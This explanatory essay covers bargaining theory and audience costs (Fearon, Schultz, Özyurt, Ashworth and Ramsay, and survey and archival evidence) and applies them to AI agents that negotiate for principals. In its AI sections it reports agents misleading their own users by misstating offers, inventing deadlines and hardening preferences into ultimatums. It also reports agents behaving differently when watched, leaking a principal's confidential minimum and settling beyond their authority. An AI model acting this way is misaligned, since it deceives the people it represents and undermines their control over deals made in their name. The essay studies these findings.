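# Audience costs, face-saving exits and backing down when AI agents negotiate for others

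## Threats, concessions and agents who bargain for someone else

In bargaining, parties with conflicting interests look for terms that each of them prefers to having no agreement. They often use representatives, such as lawyers or diplomats. The principal is the person, firm or government that a representative acts for and that bears the result. Principals have begun to use AI agents as representatives. These agents are software, usually built on a language model, that exchanges messages with the other side and can close a deal. Anyone who makes threats and demands will sometimes need to withdraw one, and it is not obvious whether an AI representative makes that harder or easier. The answer depends on a few ideas from bargaining theory that predate AI agents by decades.

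### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

Suppose a seller will not sell a machine for less than 60, because a dealer has already offered her that much, and the buyer can pay at most 100. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal. Any price between them leaves both better off, and the interval from 60 to 100 is the bargaining range. At a price of 75, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 25. The gains add up to 40 at any price in the range, so the two share an interest in trading and disagree only about how to split the 40.

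Disputes backed by force work the same way. Suppose two states claim a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side (half of 100, less 20), so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), made this the central puzzle in the study of war. Because both sides always lose something by fighting, under very broad conditions there is a settlement they would both prefer, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach it.

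Part of the explanation is resolve, which is a party's willingness to accept conflict, or no deal, rather than yield. A state that would lose only 5 by fighting expects 45 from a war and will hold out for at least that. Its rival cannot tell whether it would lose 5 or 20, and a state that would lose 20 has good reason to act as if it would lose only 5. Fearon's first mechanism is this combination of private information and an incentive to misrepresent it.

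The sale of the machine shows how bargaining can end in an impasse, meaning without agreement, even when neither side makes a mistake. Suppose the seller values the machine at 60, thinks the buyer is equally likely to have 100 or only 70, and can make one final demand. If she asks for 70, she gains 10 for certain. If she asks for 100 (or slightly less), she gains 40 half the time, which is 20 on average. So she asks for 100, and half the time she loses a sale that would have benefited both of them. Asking for 70 is better for her only if she thinks there is less than a one in four chance that the buyer has 100. A buyer with 70 can tell her so, but a buyer with 100 would say the same thing. The message is cheap talk, which costs nothing to send and binds nobody.

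Fearon's second mechanism is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good bargain but one of them would later have reason to break it. A rising state may promise its declining rival that it will stay moderate, but it would gain by breaking that promise once it is strong. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now. A buyer who offers 90 in instalments after delivery is in much the same position if no court will make him pay, and a sensible seller might take 65 in cash instead. Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but finds them less convincing as a cause of war because the parties can usually add side payments or link the dispute to another issue.

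### Commitment, credibility and the price of withdrawing

A commitment is a limit that a party puts on its own later choices. In bargaining, it has force only to the extent that it is credible, meaning that the other side believes it. An economic theory paper, *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), measures credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. A contract has full credibility if the party considering it is certain that the other will honour it, none if it is certain of a breach, and partial credibility if both remain possible. In the paper's model, a party that breaks its word faces whatever remedy the law imposes, such as a court's liquidation of a borrower's assets. The credibility of a threat similarly depends on whether the other side expects that, when the time comes, the sender will be better off carrying it out than dropping it.

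Negotiators often try to gain credibility without giving anything up for it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes commitment tactics, an idea it takes from a 1956 work by the economist Thomas Schelling. A negotiator using such a tactic presents a position as fixed, or as beyond their authority to change, to force a concession. They might say, "My boss won't let me go above 75."

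Taking back such a statement can hurt the person who made it. Suppose the buyer tells the seller and his own colleagues that 75 is his final offer. The seller refuses but would accept 80. Had the buyer kept quiet, paying 80 would have left him 20 better off than no deal. Now, if he pays 80, the seller will discount his next "final" offer, and the colleagues who heard him promise 75 will think less of him. If these losses come to more than 20, he walks away from a deal he would have accepted before making the statement. Backing down, meaning withdrawing a threat or demand after making it, can therefore leave a negotiator worse off than if he had never made it. Political scientists call the loss of standing with the colleagues an audience cost. The prospect of that loss also gave the seller some reason to believe the buyer.

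### What a language-model agent does when it negotiates

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when a developer puts it in software that gives it instructions and incoming messages and carries out the actions it selects. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gives an unusually complete specification of a negotiating agent. The study tested 17 models in simulated consumer disputes and private sales.

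The model receives its mandate, the principal's instructions and limits, as text. Liu's version has two thresholds. The seller of the machine might tell the agent to accept any offer of 80 or more, ask first about anything between 60 and 80, and never go below 60. The text also includes facts about the case, some of them confidential, and a list of documents the agent may share. In 30 percent of Liu's situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through, and an agent that then settles on the old terms has exceeded its authority.

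On each turn, the model may first write private reasoning that the other side does not receive. (Liu switched this off where the model allowed it, so that all agents answered in the same format.) The model then writes a message in ordinary language and chooses one action from a fixed list: propose terms, accept or reject them, share a document, consult the principal, escalate the case or end the talks. Only an acceptance closes the deal. The message and the action don't have to match, so an agent can write that 85 is its final price and propose 80 on its next turn. Some of Liu's scripted counterparties bluff this way, declaring a final offer and then improving it after two firm refusals.

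An agent's words still matter because they carry information. Liu wrote a careful rule-based agent that captured on average 0.70 of the available gain, on a scale where 0 is the principal's reservation value and 1 is the best terms a faithful agent could reach. When Liu added one sentence in which the agent stated its limit, the gain fell to 0.00 because the scripted counterparty offered exactly that amount and did not move. The language models revealed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of episodes, depending on the model.

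Liu acknowledges that this counterparty is harsher than most, because today's language models often fail to exploit a limit that the other side has revealed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides a small example. In this week-long market, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. One buyer's agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, but the seller's agent asked for only $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Each agent got its instructions from an interview of less than ten minutes. Once trading began, humans could not steer the agents and did not have to approve deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

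### Where such agents bargain in 2026

Household bills are the most visible case. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several products already on sale, including Pine AI (Li's employer), which handles billing disputes and cancellations by phone. *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* (Loupia, 2026) describes American AI agents that search their users' bank statements for forgotten subscriptions and then haggle with customer service. Insurers and telecoms companies, which used to profit from their customers' inertia, now face agents that can keep negotiating without tiring.

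Other agents make phone calls more generally. Grok Bot, the subject of PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), phones businesses for paying subscribers, waits on hold, books appointments, negotiates bills and produces a live transcript. Much of what people ask these products to do involves no haggling. A San Francisco executive coach told CBS News, in *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, that she uses her agent to return online purchases.

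Companies use agents for procurement, especially for purchases too small to justify a human buyer's time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum with thousands of suppliers, and that other vendors manage negotiations for Boeing and BP, though its sources for this are largely the vendors' own websites. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) says companies are still working out how much authority to give the software.

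In diplomacy and war, by contrast, the evidence concerns advice and simulation, including experiments that place language models in invented crises. In *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, a 2024 commentary for Harvard's Belfer Center, Gerald McMahon imagines officials rehearsing a negotiation against an avatar of their opposite number, and presents even this as a future possibility. A minister can ignore an adviser's bad draft, whereas a firm whose agent has accepted a supplier's price is committed to the purchase. We may therefore learn little about ultimatums between states from findings about procurement contracts, or vice versa.

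### Two opposed hypotheses

On one view, delegation to AI hardens positions. A human negotiator gets tired or embarrassed, or senses that the other side is about to leave, and shaves the demand. A limit in a text file is subject to none of this. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, works out a theoretical model of what can follow. The seller's agent must leave the buyer a share η of the item's value as that agent estimates it (call the estimate S). The buyer's agent must obtain a share σ of the value as it estimates it (B). They can trade only if

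(1 − η) × S ≤ (1 − σ) × B.

Suppose both principals choose the same rule, that the buyer gets 20 percent of the item's value. If the seller's agent puts the value at 100, it asks for 80. If the buyer's agent puts it at 90, it pays no more than 72. The principals agree about what is fair, but there is no sale, even if the seller would have been happy with anything above 60. Xie also finds that principals write more rigid mandates when they cannot verify what the other side's agent is doing, and allow more discretion when they can. These results assume that principals cannot override their mandates without cost once their agents have seen the relevant information, so they don't cover a seller who gets an alert on her phone and approves 72.

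Language models do respond to pressure, which is also a problem for the premise. Developers train them to be helpful to whoever they are talking to, and in a negotiation that is the other side. Li and Shi give the example of an agent selling a used car whose owner has set a private minimum of $12,000. The agent reveals the minimum when asked for its lowest price, then accepts $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave. They link this to sycophancy, the trained tendency to defer to the current speaker. Agents in supply-chain bargaining do not look especially stubborn either. Liang and Xu found that 98.9 percent of 9,840 negotiations between language models ended in agreement, and that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of cases.

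Instructions can still make an agent firmer than its principal. Liang and Xu separate a firm's real cost of delay from the patience it writes into the prompt. The patience settings account for 90 percent of the variation their design could explain in how the gains were divided, so a firm that needs a quick deal can still field an agent that bargains patiently. Both agents in the experiment were aware of these settings, though, and a real counterparty could not count on that. Tone seems to matter less. Project Deal participants who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their goods for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference came from the higher asking prices they had set.

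The opposite hypothesis is that delegation makes it easier to back down. A principal who has publicly insisted on 80 can let an agent privately explore 70 and, if word gets out, disown the agent and blame the software. This is plausible, but the counterparty will see and remember the offer of 70, even though the principal's public may not see it. The principal's ability to disown the agent is also limited. PYMNTS reports that under Grok Bot's terms, users remain legally responsible for the calls, and a transcript exists of what the bot said.

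In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, an agent consults its user through a private channel that the counterparty cannot read, and the user cannot read the messages between the two agents. The user must therefore rely on the agent's own report when deciding whether to concede. In 14.3 percent of games with a user present, agents misbehaved towards that user, for example by misstating the counterparty's offer or inventing a deadline. Pan and colleagues also track "preference hardening", in which an agent presents its user's mild preference to the other side as a fixed requirement, so the counterparty could face an ultimatum that the user never issued.

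Whether an agent's commitment is credible also depends on who can change its instructions. Suppose the seller of the machine gives her agent a floor of 75, although she would really take 60. If the buyer can verify the floor and nobody can change it before the sale closes, a buyer with 100 has to pay at least 75, and she gains by giving up the option to accept less. If he cannot verify it, the agent's claim that its floor is 75 is cheap talk, since any agent could make it. If he knows that she can change the floor whenever she likes, he can wait for her to lower it. And if he has only 70 to spend, a floor that nobody can change prevents a sale that both could have accepted.

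## How the fear of punishment for retreat makes a threat believable

When the buyer of the machine told his colleagues that 75 was his final offer, he gave himself something to lose if he raised it, and that gave the seller a reason to believe him. Political scientists worked out this logic in the 1990s with heads of government in mind, because leaders often threaten other states in front of people who can remove them from office. Most of this work starts from Fearon's crisis model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994).

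### A waiting contest in public

Two states want the same territory, which is worth 100 to each. At every moment, each state can attack, back down or escalate, which in the model means continuing the public confrontation. If either attacks, the resulting war leaves each state 30 worse off than if the dispute had never begun. If one state backs down, the other takes the territory, and the state that backed down incurs an audience cost. This cost grows as long as the confrontation lasts. One reason, according to Özyurt (2014) in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, is that the longer a leader holds a hard line, the more people at home and abroad come to believe in her resolve, and the more she loses by giving up.

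Suppose a democracy and an autocracy are disputing a territory, and each would lose 30 from war. The democracy's audience cost rises by 3 a day and the autocracy's by 1. On day 10 the democracy's audience cost reaches 30, and from then on it would rather fight than back down. This is lock-in, and the autocracy doesn't reach it until day 30. If both states know these numbers, the autocracy can see that on day 10 it will face an opponent that will never yield, and will have to choose between losing 10 by quitting and losing 30 by fighting. Since it would quit then, it does better to quit on day 0, when it loses nothing, and the democracy gets the territory without a crisis.

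Crises happen in the model because each state knows its own loss from war but not the other's. Suppose each side's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 33. Then neither side backs down after day 10. The democracy holds out past that day if its loss from war would be less than 30, which has a 91 percent chance. The autocracy holds out only if its loss would be less than 10, which has a 30 percent chance. The chance that neither backs down and they fight is therefore 28 percent.

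A state that is thinking of quitting can wait one more day in the hope that its rival quits first. That extra day adds 3 to the democracy's audience cost, so waiting is worthwhile only if there is roughly a 3 percent chance that the autocracy will give up that day. The autocracy's audience cost rises by only 1, so it needs about a 1 percent chance that the democracy will give up. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, the autocracy therefore gives up at the faster rate. It also has a 61 percent chance of conceding at the start. Each day without a retreat makes it less likely that the rival is a more timid type, so a state that has waited ten days has good evidence that its rival would fight.

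Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and suggests that this side will typically be a democracy. He also finds that military strength and national interest, so far as outsiders can observe them, have no direct effect on which side backs down once a crisis has begun, because states take them into account before they start one. If everyone can see that a defender cares deeply about a territory, only an unusually determined challenger will threaten it, and a challenger like that is hard to scare off.

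That argument about challengers comes from a companion article, Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), which replaces the waiting contest with four steps. A challenger decides whether to threaten. The defender decides whether to respond with a show of force, such as mobilizing troops. The challenger then acts or drops the matter, and if it acts, the defender fights or gives way. Some challengers that do not want a war still try a "limited probe", threatening and then withdrawing if the defender mobilizes. Mobilizing is informative because a bluffing defender has to worry about the penalty for backing down, while one willing to fight does not. Fearon notes that the penalty in this model comes from backing down, not from sending the signal. He also warns against comparing the signal to burning a bridge, since the other side may not know whether the bridge has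 really burned.

### When an audience cost stops a bluff, and when it causes a fight

Consider a side that is unresolved, in the sense that it would rather drop its demand than fight for it. It gets 100 if the other side yields, 0 if it never makes a threat, −30 if it fights, and −*a* if it makes a threat and backs down, where *a* is its audience cost. The other side yields with chance *q*. If it does not yield, the unresolved side has to choose between retreating and fighting, so a bluff is worth one of two amounts:

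Bluff, then retreat: 100*q* − *a*(1 − *q*)

Bluff, then fight: 100*q* − 30(1 − *q*)

Never making a threat is worth 0, so the unresolved side will bluff only if one of these is positive.

| Audience cost *a* | Retreat, *q* = 0.2 | Fight, *q* = 0.2 | Retreat, *q* = 0.3 | Fight, *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | −4 | 23 | 9 |
| 25 | 0 | −4 | 12.5 | 9 |
| 40 | −12 | −4 | 2 | 9 |

At *q* = 0.2, the audience cost works as Fearon's theory suggests. Bluffing is worthwhile at a cost of 10 and breaks even at 25, and above 25 the unresolved side makes no threat. At *q* = 0.3, no audience cost can stop the bluff, because threatening and then fighting is worth 9. The audience cost then only determines what the bluffer does if the other side stands firm: it retreats if the cost is below 30 and fights a war it didn't want if the cost is above 30. Audience costs can deter the bluff only when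 *q* is below 30/130, or about 23 percent.

Such large audience costs may occur in practice. Using survey experiments, *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager, 2011) found that a president could lose so much approval by backing down that in some circumstances he would be sure to prefer fighting a war he would not win.

The table holds *q* fixed, but in equilibrium it changes. If an audience cost of 25 stops every bluff, the other side can infer that any threat is genuine, so it yields more often. That raises *q* above 0.2, and bluffing becomes worthwhile again. For audience costs below 30, the equilibrium is the point where an unresolved side is indifferent between bluffing and keeping quiet, which is *q* = *a*/(100 + *a*). Threats therefore succeed 9 percent of the time at an audience cost of 10 and 20 percent at 25. A party with more to lose by retreating can have its threats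 believed more often before bluffing becomes worthwhile. Above 30, a party that makes a threat will always carry it out, so *q* depends only on the other side's willingness to fight.

### Tying hands or paying up front

A party can also show resolve by spending money before anyone tests its threat. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares this sunk-cost signal with tying hands. A firm sends a sunk-cost signal when it pays lawyers to prepare a lawsuit, and it ties its hands when it promises its shareholders that it will sue.

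With the payoffs above and *q* = 0.2, an unresolved side gains nothing by bluffing if it must first spend 20 on mobilizing, so a sunk cost of 20 deters bluffs about as well as an audience cost of 25. The two methods differ much more for a resolved side. Suppose fighting is worth +10 to it. It never backs down, so it never incurs the audience cost, and a threat that ties its hands is worth 100 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 28. If it has to mobilize first, the same threat is worth only 28 − 20 = 8.

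Tying hands has a drawback when the other side refuses to yield. A state that has spent 20 on mobilization has lost the money whatever it does next, so it can still back down if it dislikes war, but a state that has tied its hands with an audience cost above 30 will fight. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though having that option creates a greater risk of war than sunk-cost signals do.

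Fearon also finds that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never create a cost and then fail to respond when challenged. Real leaders sometimes do, and Fearon lists this as a puzzle his results leave open. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offers a partial answer. Mobilizing troops costs money whatever happens, and it also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. In a model where one action has both effects, bluffing can occur in equilibrium.

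### Why punish a retreat at all?

Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, asks why voters would punish a leader for backing down. Bluffing is sometimes the best available strategy, so it is odd for voters to punish a leader for trying it. One reply is that the country does better if its citizens can commit to punishing retreat, because the leader's threats then work more often. Fearon describes this as the "wage contract" that citizens would want to write for their leader. But once a bluff has failed, punishment can't change what happened, and Schultz doubts that voters would bother to carry it out. Fearon also suggests that voters care about national honour. Schultz thinks this fits many historical cases but isn't convinced that such behaviour is fully rational.

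Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, gives voters a forward-looking reason to punish a leader who backs down. Voters can't observe how able their leader is, but ability affects how crises turn out. A capable leader expects an intervention to go well and will carry out her threat. If a leader makes a threat and then does nothing, voters infer that she expected to do badly, and they replace her. In equilibrium, only the least competent leaders make promises they do not keep. Research described in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* gives some support to the idea that voters think this way. It found that domestic audiences care more about a leader's competence than about the nation's reputation. Schultz objects that a leader who never made the threat has also failed to intervene, and it is not clear why voters should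 think better of her.

In *The accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) ask which rule for keeping or dismissing a leader would be best for citizens who care only about territory and the cost of war, not about consistency. In their model, a leader learns privately how likely her country is to win a war. She can then leave things as they are or demand more. If she demands more, the rival either fights or offers a new division of the territory, and she either accepts the offer or goes to war. The leader wants to stay in office and may bear less of the cost of war than an ordinary citizen does.

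Ashworth and Ramsay separate two punishments that other authors often lump together. Citizens can treat a leader who backs down worse than one who never started a crisis, or worse than one who went to war. In their model, backing down means settling after making a demand. Suppose the country starts with half the territory, war costs each side a tenth of the territory's total value, and the leader bears half the cost that a citizen does. By their formulas, one of the best rules for citizens is to keep the leader in office for certain if she stays out of a crisis, with 80 percent probability if she settles, and with 75 percent if she fights. If war costs each side three tenths instead, the figures become 100, 60 and 65 percent.

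In both cases, settling is worse for the leader than never having started. Without that penalty, a leader in a weak position would start a crisis just to collect the rival's offer, and the rival, expecting this, would offer less. Whether settling should be worse than fighting depends on how damaging war is. When the damage is low enough that war sometimes happens, citizens want to restrain a leader who doesn't bear all of it, so they punish fighting more. They punish settling more only when war is so damaging that the rival always offers enough to avoid it. The theory of lock-in needs an audience that prefers a fight to a retreat, but on this account sensible voters would act that way only where no fight was going to happen.

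These figures assume that citizens can see that a settlement was reached but not its terms. If they can also see the terms, they can threaten to dismiss a leader who accepts too little. The rival then offers just enough for the leader to keep her job, so no leader is ever seen losing office for accepting a bad deal. A historian who found no punished leaders therefore could not conclude that leaders had nothing to fear. Ashworth and Ramsay do not fully answer Schultz, though, because the citizens in their model follow a rule fixed in advance and might not stick to it afterwards.

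*Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz, 1998) explains how a threat can be credible even if voters don't punish bluffing as such. The government and an opposition party both declare openly whether they support using force, and the rival state listens to both. An opposition party that wants to win the next election has little reason to support an unpopular threat, so a government struggles to hide a lack of public backing. If the opposition does support the threat, the rival has better evidence that it is real. Schultz later found that between 1816 and 1980, states were less likely to respond with force to a threat from a democracy than to one from a non-democracy, which fits his theory and Fearon's equally well. The theories differ on retreat, because in Schultz's the opposition's support can make a threat credible without the leader having to make backing down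 more painful.

### When a stronger audience is a handicap

In Fearon's model, each side would always like to have a more demanding audience. Özyurt shows that this depends on what the two sides suspect about each other. He keeps the waiting contest but adds a chance, *z*, that a leader is obstinate and will never back down, whatever the stakes. She might be certain, for example, that her legislature would never ratify a concession. An ordinary leader can pretend to be obstinate by holding out. The side with the larger audience cost then has the advantage only if

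*v*/*w* > *z*/(1 − *z*),

where *v* is the value of the prize and *w* is the loss from war.

The democracy's audience costs again rise by 3 a day and the autocracy's by 1. War again costs each of them 30, but the territory is worth only 10, and each side is as likely to be obstinate as not. The left side of the inequality is now a third and the right side is 1. The autocracy has to be giving up at a rate of about 30 percent a day to make it worthwhile for the democracy to wait at the start of the crisis, while the democracy has to be giving up at only about 10 percent a day to make it worthwhile for the autocracy. An autocracy that is still holding out after three days is therefore almost certainly obstinate, and early on day 4 the democracy becomes sure of it. The democracy would not reach lock-in until day 10, so it gives up if it isn't obstinate. Because it foresees this, it has a one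 in three chance of conceding at the very start. If the territory is worth 100, the left side rises to 3.3 and Fearon's result holds again.

Özyurt also distinguishes the size of an audience cost from how fast it grows. A state always benefits if its audience cost starts higher than its rival's and then grows at the same rate, but it may not benefit if its cost only grows faster. He thinks this could help explain why leaders use public threats selectively. For example, George H. W. Bush threatened Iraq explicitly in 1990, but both he and Bill Clinton were vague about Bosnia.

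*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) examines how audience costs affect the amount of conflict. It fits a model of repeated disputes to monthly records of military incidents between 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. It then calculates what would change if one country's audience costs rose, repeating this for each country in every pair. In 78 percent of cases, the country would back down less often. In 81 percent, it would start more disputes, because it could expect its opponent to give way.

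Raising a country's audience costs also changes how its opponents behave. In 84 percent of cases, the opponent would start fewer disputes. With both countries' reactions included, higher audience costs for one country would make peace more common in 65 percent of cases, and an equal rise for both would make it more common in 80 percent of pairs. These figures are calculated from a fitted model, and nobody has observed a country's audience costs rising while everything else stayed the same. They suggest that a strong audience makes its own country more aggressive and its neighbours more careful, and that the second effect is usually larger.

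### Boards, members, customers and followers

Most of this also applies to negotiators without armies. A threat can tie a firm's hands if some audience sees both the threat and the retreat and can make the firm suffer for backing down, provided the counterparty knows this. A union leader who promises her members a 5 percent raise or a strike fits these conditions well, since members can vote her out. A chief executive's board usually sees the terms of a settlement, so it resembles Ashworth and Ramsay's better-informed citizens. It can say in advance which deals it would consider too poor. A retailer's customers may hear it threaten to drop a brand, but they rarely learn what it paid, and many would be glad if it kept the brand. If someone vows to thousands of followers that he will never settle a lawsuit, each new post may make settling more embarrassing. Özyurt finds that audience costs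 that grow like this are not always an advantage.

*Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay, 2019), an earlier draft of the same research, cites economic models of people who bargain for a constituency. In one, by Perry and Samuelson, the constituency always has to approve the final deal. If the talks are open, it can also dismiss its negotiator partway through, which makes negotiators bargain harder.

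Lock-in can happen at a lower audience cost in commerce than in war, because the alternative to a deal is often just to walk away. In the example with the two states, the audience cost had to exceed 30 before a bluffer would rather fight than back down. The buyer of the machine would gain 20 by paying 80, so he would rather walk away once the audience cost exceeded 20. If the seller insists on 95, the buyer gains only 5, and mild embarrassment in front of his colleagues could be enough to prevent the sale.

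When an AI agent bargains for a principal, the agent can make the threat, but the principal bears the audience cost. The leaders in these models weigh the loss of office against the deal in front of them. An agent can do the same only if its mandate includes what its principal stands to lose. Suppose a buyer has told his colleagues that he won't pay more than 75 for a machine, and going back on this would cost him 25, but the mandate he gives his agent includes only the machine's value to him, which is 100. The agent will accept a price of 80, leaving him 5 worse off than with no deal. If instead the agent invents the limit of 75 in private messages, the claim is cheap talk, because the buyer's colleagues never hear it.

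Özyurt's obstinate leader also closely resembles an agent with a limit it has no authority to change. A counterparty that meets many such agents has reason to think that *z* is high. If the sum in dispute is also small compared with what both sides would lose in a breakdown, his inequality fails, and a firm that has campaigned publicly for its demand could do worse than a quieter one.

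## Whether audiences punish leaders who back down

Fearon assumed in his crisis model that audiences punish leaders who back down, but Schultz doubted that voters would bother. Political scientists have since looked for this punishment in survey experiments, diplomatic archives and statistical records of disputes. They find it readily in surveys but have much more trouble finding it in real crises, and they disagree about whether that is because it is rare or because leaders take care to avoid it.

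### What people tell survey researchers

Michael Tomz's experiments, published in 2007, set the pattern for most later ones. American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back but sent no troops when the attack continued. The United States did not fight in either version, so any difference in approval must come from the threat and its withdrawal. Respondents thought worse of the president who had made the threat, and the penalty grew if he had escalated further before backing down. Researchers who repeated the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States got similar results.

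Tomz's comparison mixes two complaints, though. Some people dislike a president who says one thing and does another, and some dislike a president who threatens war at all. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) separates the first complaint, about inconsistency, from the second, about belligerence. Suppose 60 percent of voters approve of a president who stays out, 50 percent approve of one who has just made a threat, and 35 percent still approve after he withdraws it. Tomz's comparison would give an audience cost of 25 points. But he lost 10 of those points by making the threat and, as with money spent on mobilization, can't get them back by carrying it out. Only the other 15 depend on what he does next, so only they can help commit him to carrying out the threat.

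Kertzer and Brutger conclude that experiments using the older design may overestimate how much people care about consistency. Hawks mainly punish leaders for inconsistency, while doves mainly punish them for belligerence. A public threat can therefore commit a leader who relies on hawks to following through, but a leader who relies on doves loses support when she makes the threat and loses little more by dropping it.

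If people valued consistency for its own sake, they would also punish a leader who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, tested this with American respondents. The president lost support for breaking a promise to stay out, but he lost more for backing down from a threat. The smaller effect may not be stable, since Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, reports that he and a co-author failed to find it when they repeated the experiment.

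People's views about a policy can also outweigh any concern about a broken commitment. In *Promises or policies* (2014), an experiment about trade agreements, learning that their leader had gone back on a commitment made a difference only to respondents with no opinion on trade policy. Interest groups that follow an issue closely usually care about the outcome, so the people best placed to notice a retreat may be the least bothered by the inconsistency.

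It is also unclear why respondents punish a retreat. One common explanation is that they worry a bluff damages their country's reputation. The experiment described in Duck of Minerva tested this by telling some Americans that the leader was their own president and others that he led a foreign state. Concern for America's reputation gives Americans no reason to mind a foreign leader's empty threat, yet respondents disapproved of leaders who backed down whatever their nationality. The audience cost, which is the difference in approval between a leader who stays out and one who makes a threat and then backs down, was smaller for foreign leaders. But this was almost entirely because respondents approved less of foreign leaders who stayed out, not because they were more forgiving of those who backed down.

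### The missing cases

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945, with particular attention to Suez, the Iran hostage crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Cuban missile crisis. They found hardly any in which fear of punishment for an empty threat had much effect on the outcome. The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises.

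Part of Snyder and Borghard's explanation is that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory needs. They cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a commitment the threatener did not already have. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of a particular military action. A vague threat is less believable than a specific one, but it lets a leader find out how much risk the other side will run before deciding how far to go. Voters also find it hard to tell whether a leader has backed down from a threat that named no date, place or action.

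Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight, and some were looking for a way to justify an attack. This is partly consistent with signalling theory, which predicts that clear threats come from resolved leaders. But because these leaders had decided beforehand, their ultimatums don't show that a leader who would have preferred to back down was unable to.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches the leader's words. They found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs seemed to matter, the public had usually wanted a hard line from the start and had pushed the leader into making the threat. A leader who then retreats both defies hawkish voters and breaks her word, so it is hard to tell which of the two voters are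 punishing.

A government can lose standing without threatening anyone, because people may feel humiliated when a rival seizes something they care about, whether or not their leader promised to stop it. Snyder and Borghard quote Schelling's remark that someone who is publicly invited to play chicken and declines has "just played". Suppose a leader would lose 20 points of standing by doing nothing, and 22 by making a threat and then doing nothing. She has a strong reason to resist the rival, but her audience cost is only 2, because the term covers only the extra loss caused by the threat. A historian who attributes all 22 points to the broken threat will greatly exaggerate its effect.

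An audience cost makes a threat more believable only if the target knows about it, and Snyder and Borghard's last argument is that authoritarian leaders often fail to recognize such costs in democratic politics. One of Fearon's motivating examples was Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba. According to the theory, speaking so publicly meant Kennedy would be punished at home if he retreated, and Khrushchev gave way because he understood this. But Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account. If so, Kennedy may have risked a good deal at home without gaining any leverage.

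Some cases suggest that audiences do punish leaders who back down. ScienceGate's *audience costs*, a listing of research, includes a study of the dispute over Schleswig-Holstein. In 1863 the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would not be fighting Denmark alone. Prussia and Austria attacked the next year, Britain did nothing, and the House of Lords censured his government. The study suggests that leaders may learn about audience costs only by suffering them, which would help to explain why an experienced politician made a threat he didn't carry out. But the government survived a vote in the House of Commons, so Palmerston stayed in office even in this unusually clear case.

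### Do threats from democracies work better?

If voters punish bluffs, and if democratic leaders are more exposed to voters, threats from democracies should succeed more often. For years the statistical evidence seemed to support this, including Schultz's finding that states were less likely to answer a democracy's threat with force. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the data sets researchers had used and found that many of the disputes in them involved no threat. The data also recorded whether the target state responded with force, which doesn't show whether a threat worked, because a state can refrain from force while ignoring the threat or while giving in to it. Downes and Sechser then used a data set of actual demands backed by threats and found that democracies succeeded no more often than other states.

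That result may mean that audience costs do little, or that autocrats face them too. Jessica Weeks had argued for the second possibility in 2008. She held that an audience must have the means and motive to remove the leader, must think that making a threat and dropping it is worse than never making one, and must be visible to foreign governments. These conditions can be met without elections. In 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Khrushchev, who did not control the secret police and so did not learn of the plot in time. Nearly all of them kept their positions afterwards. Members of Argentina's military junta ousted three of their leaders between 1976 and 1983.

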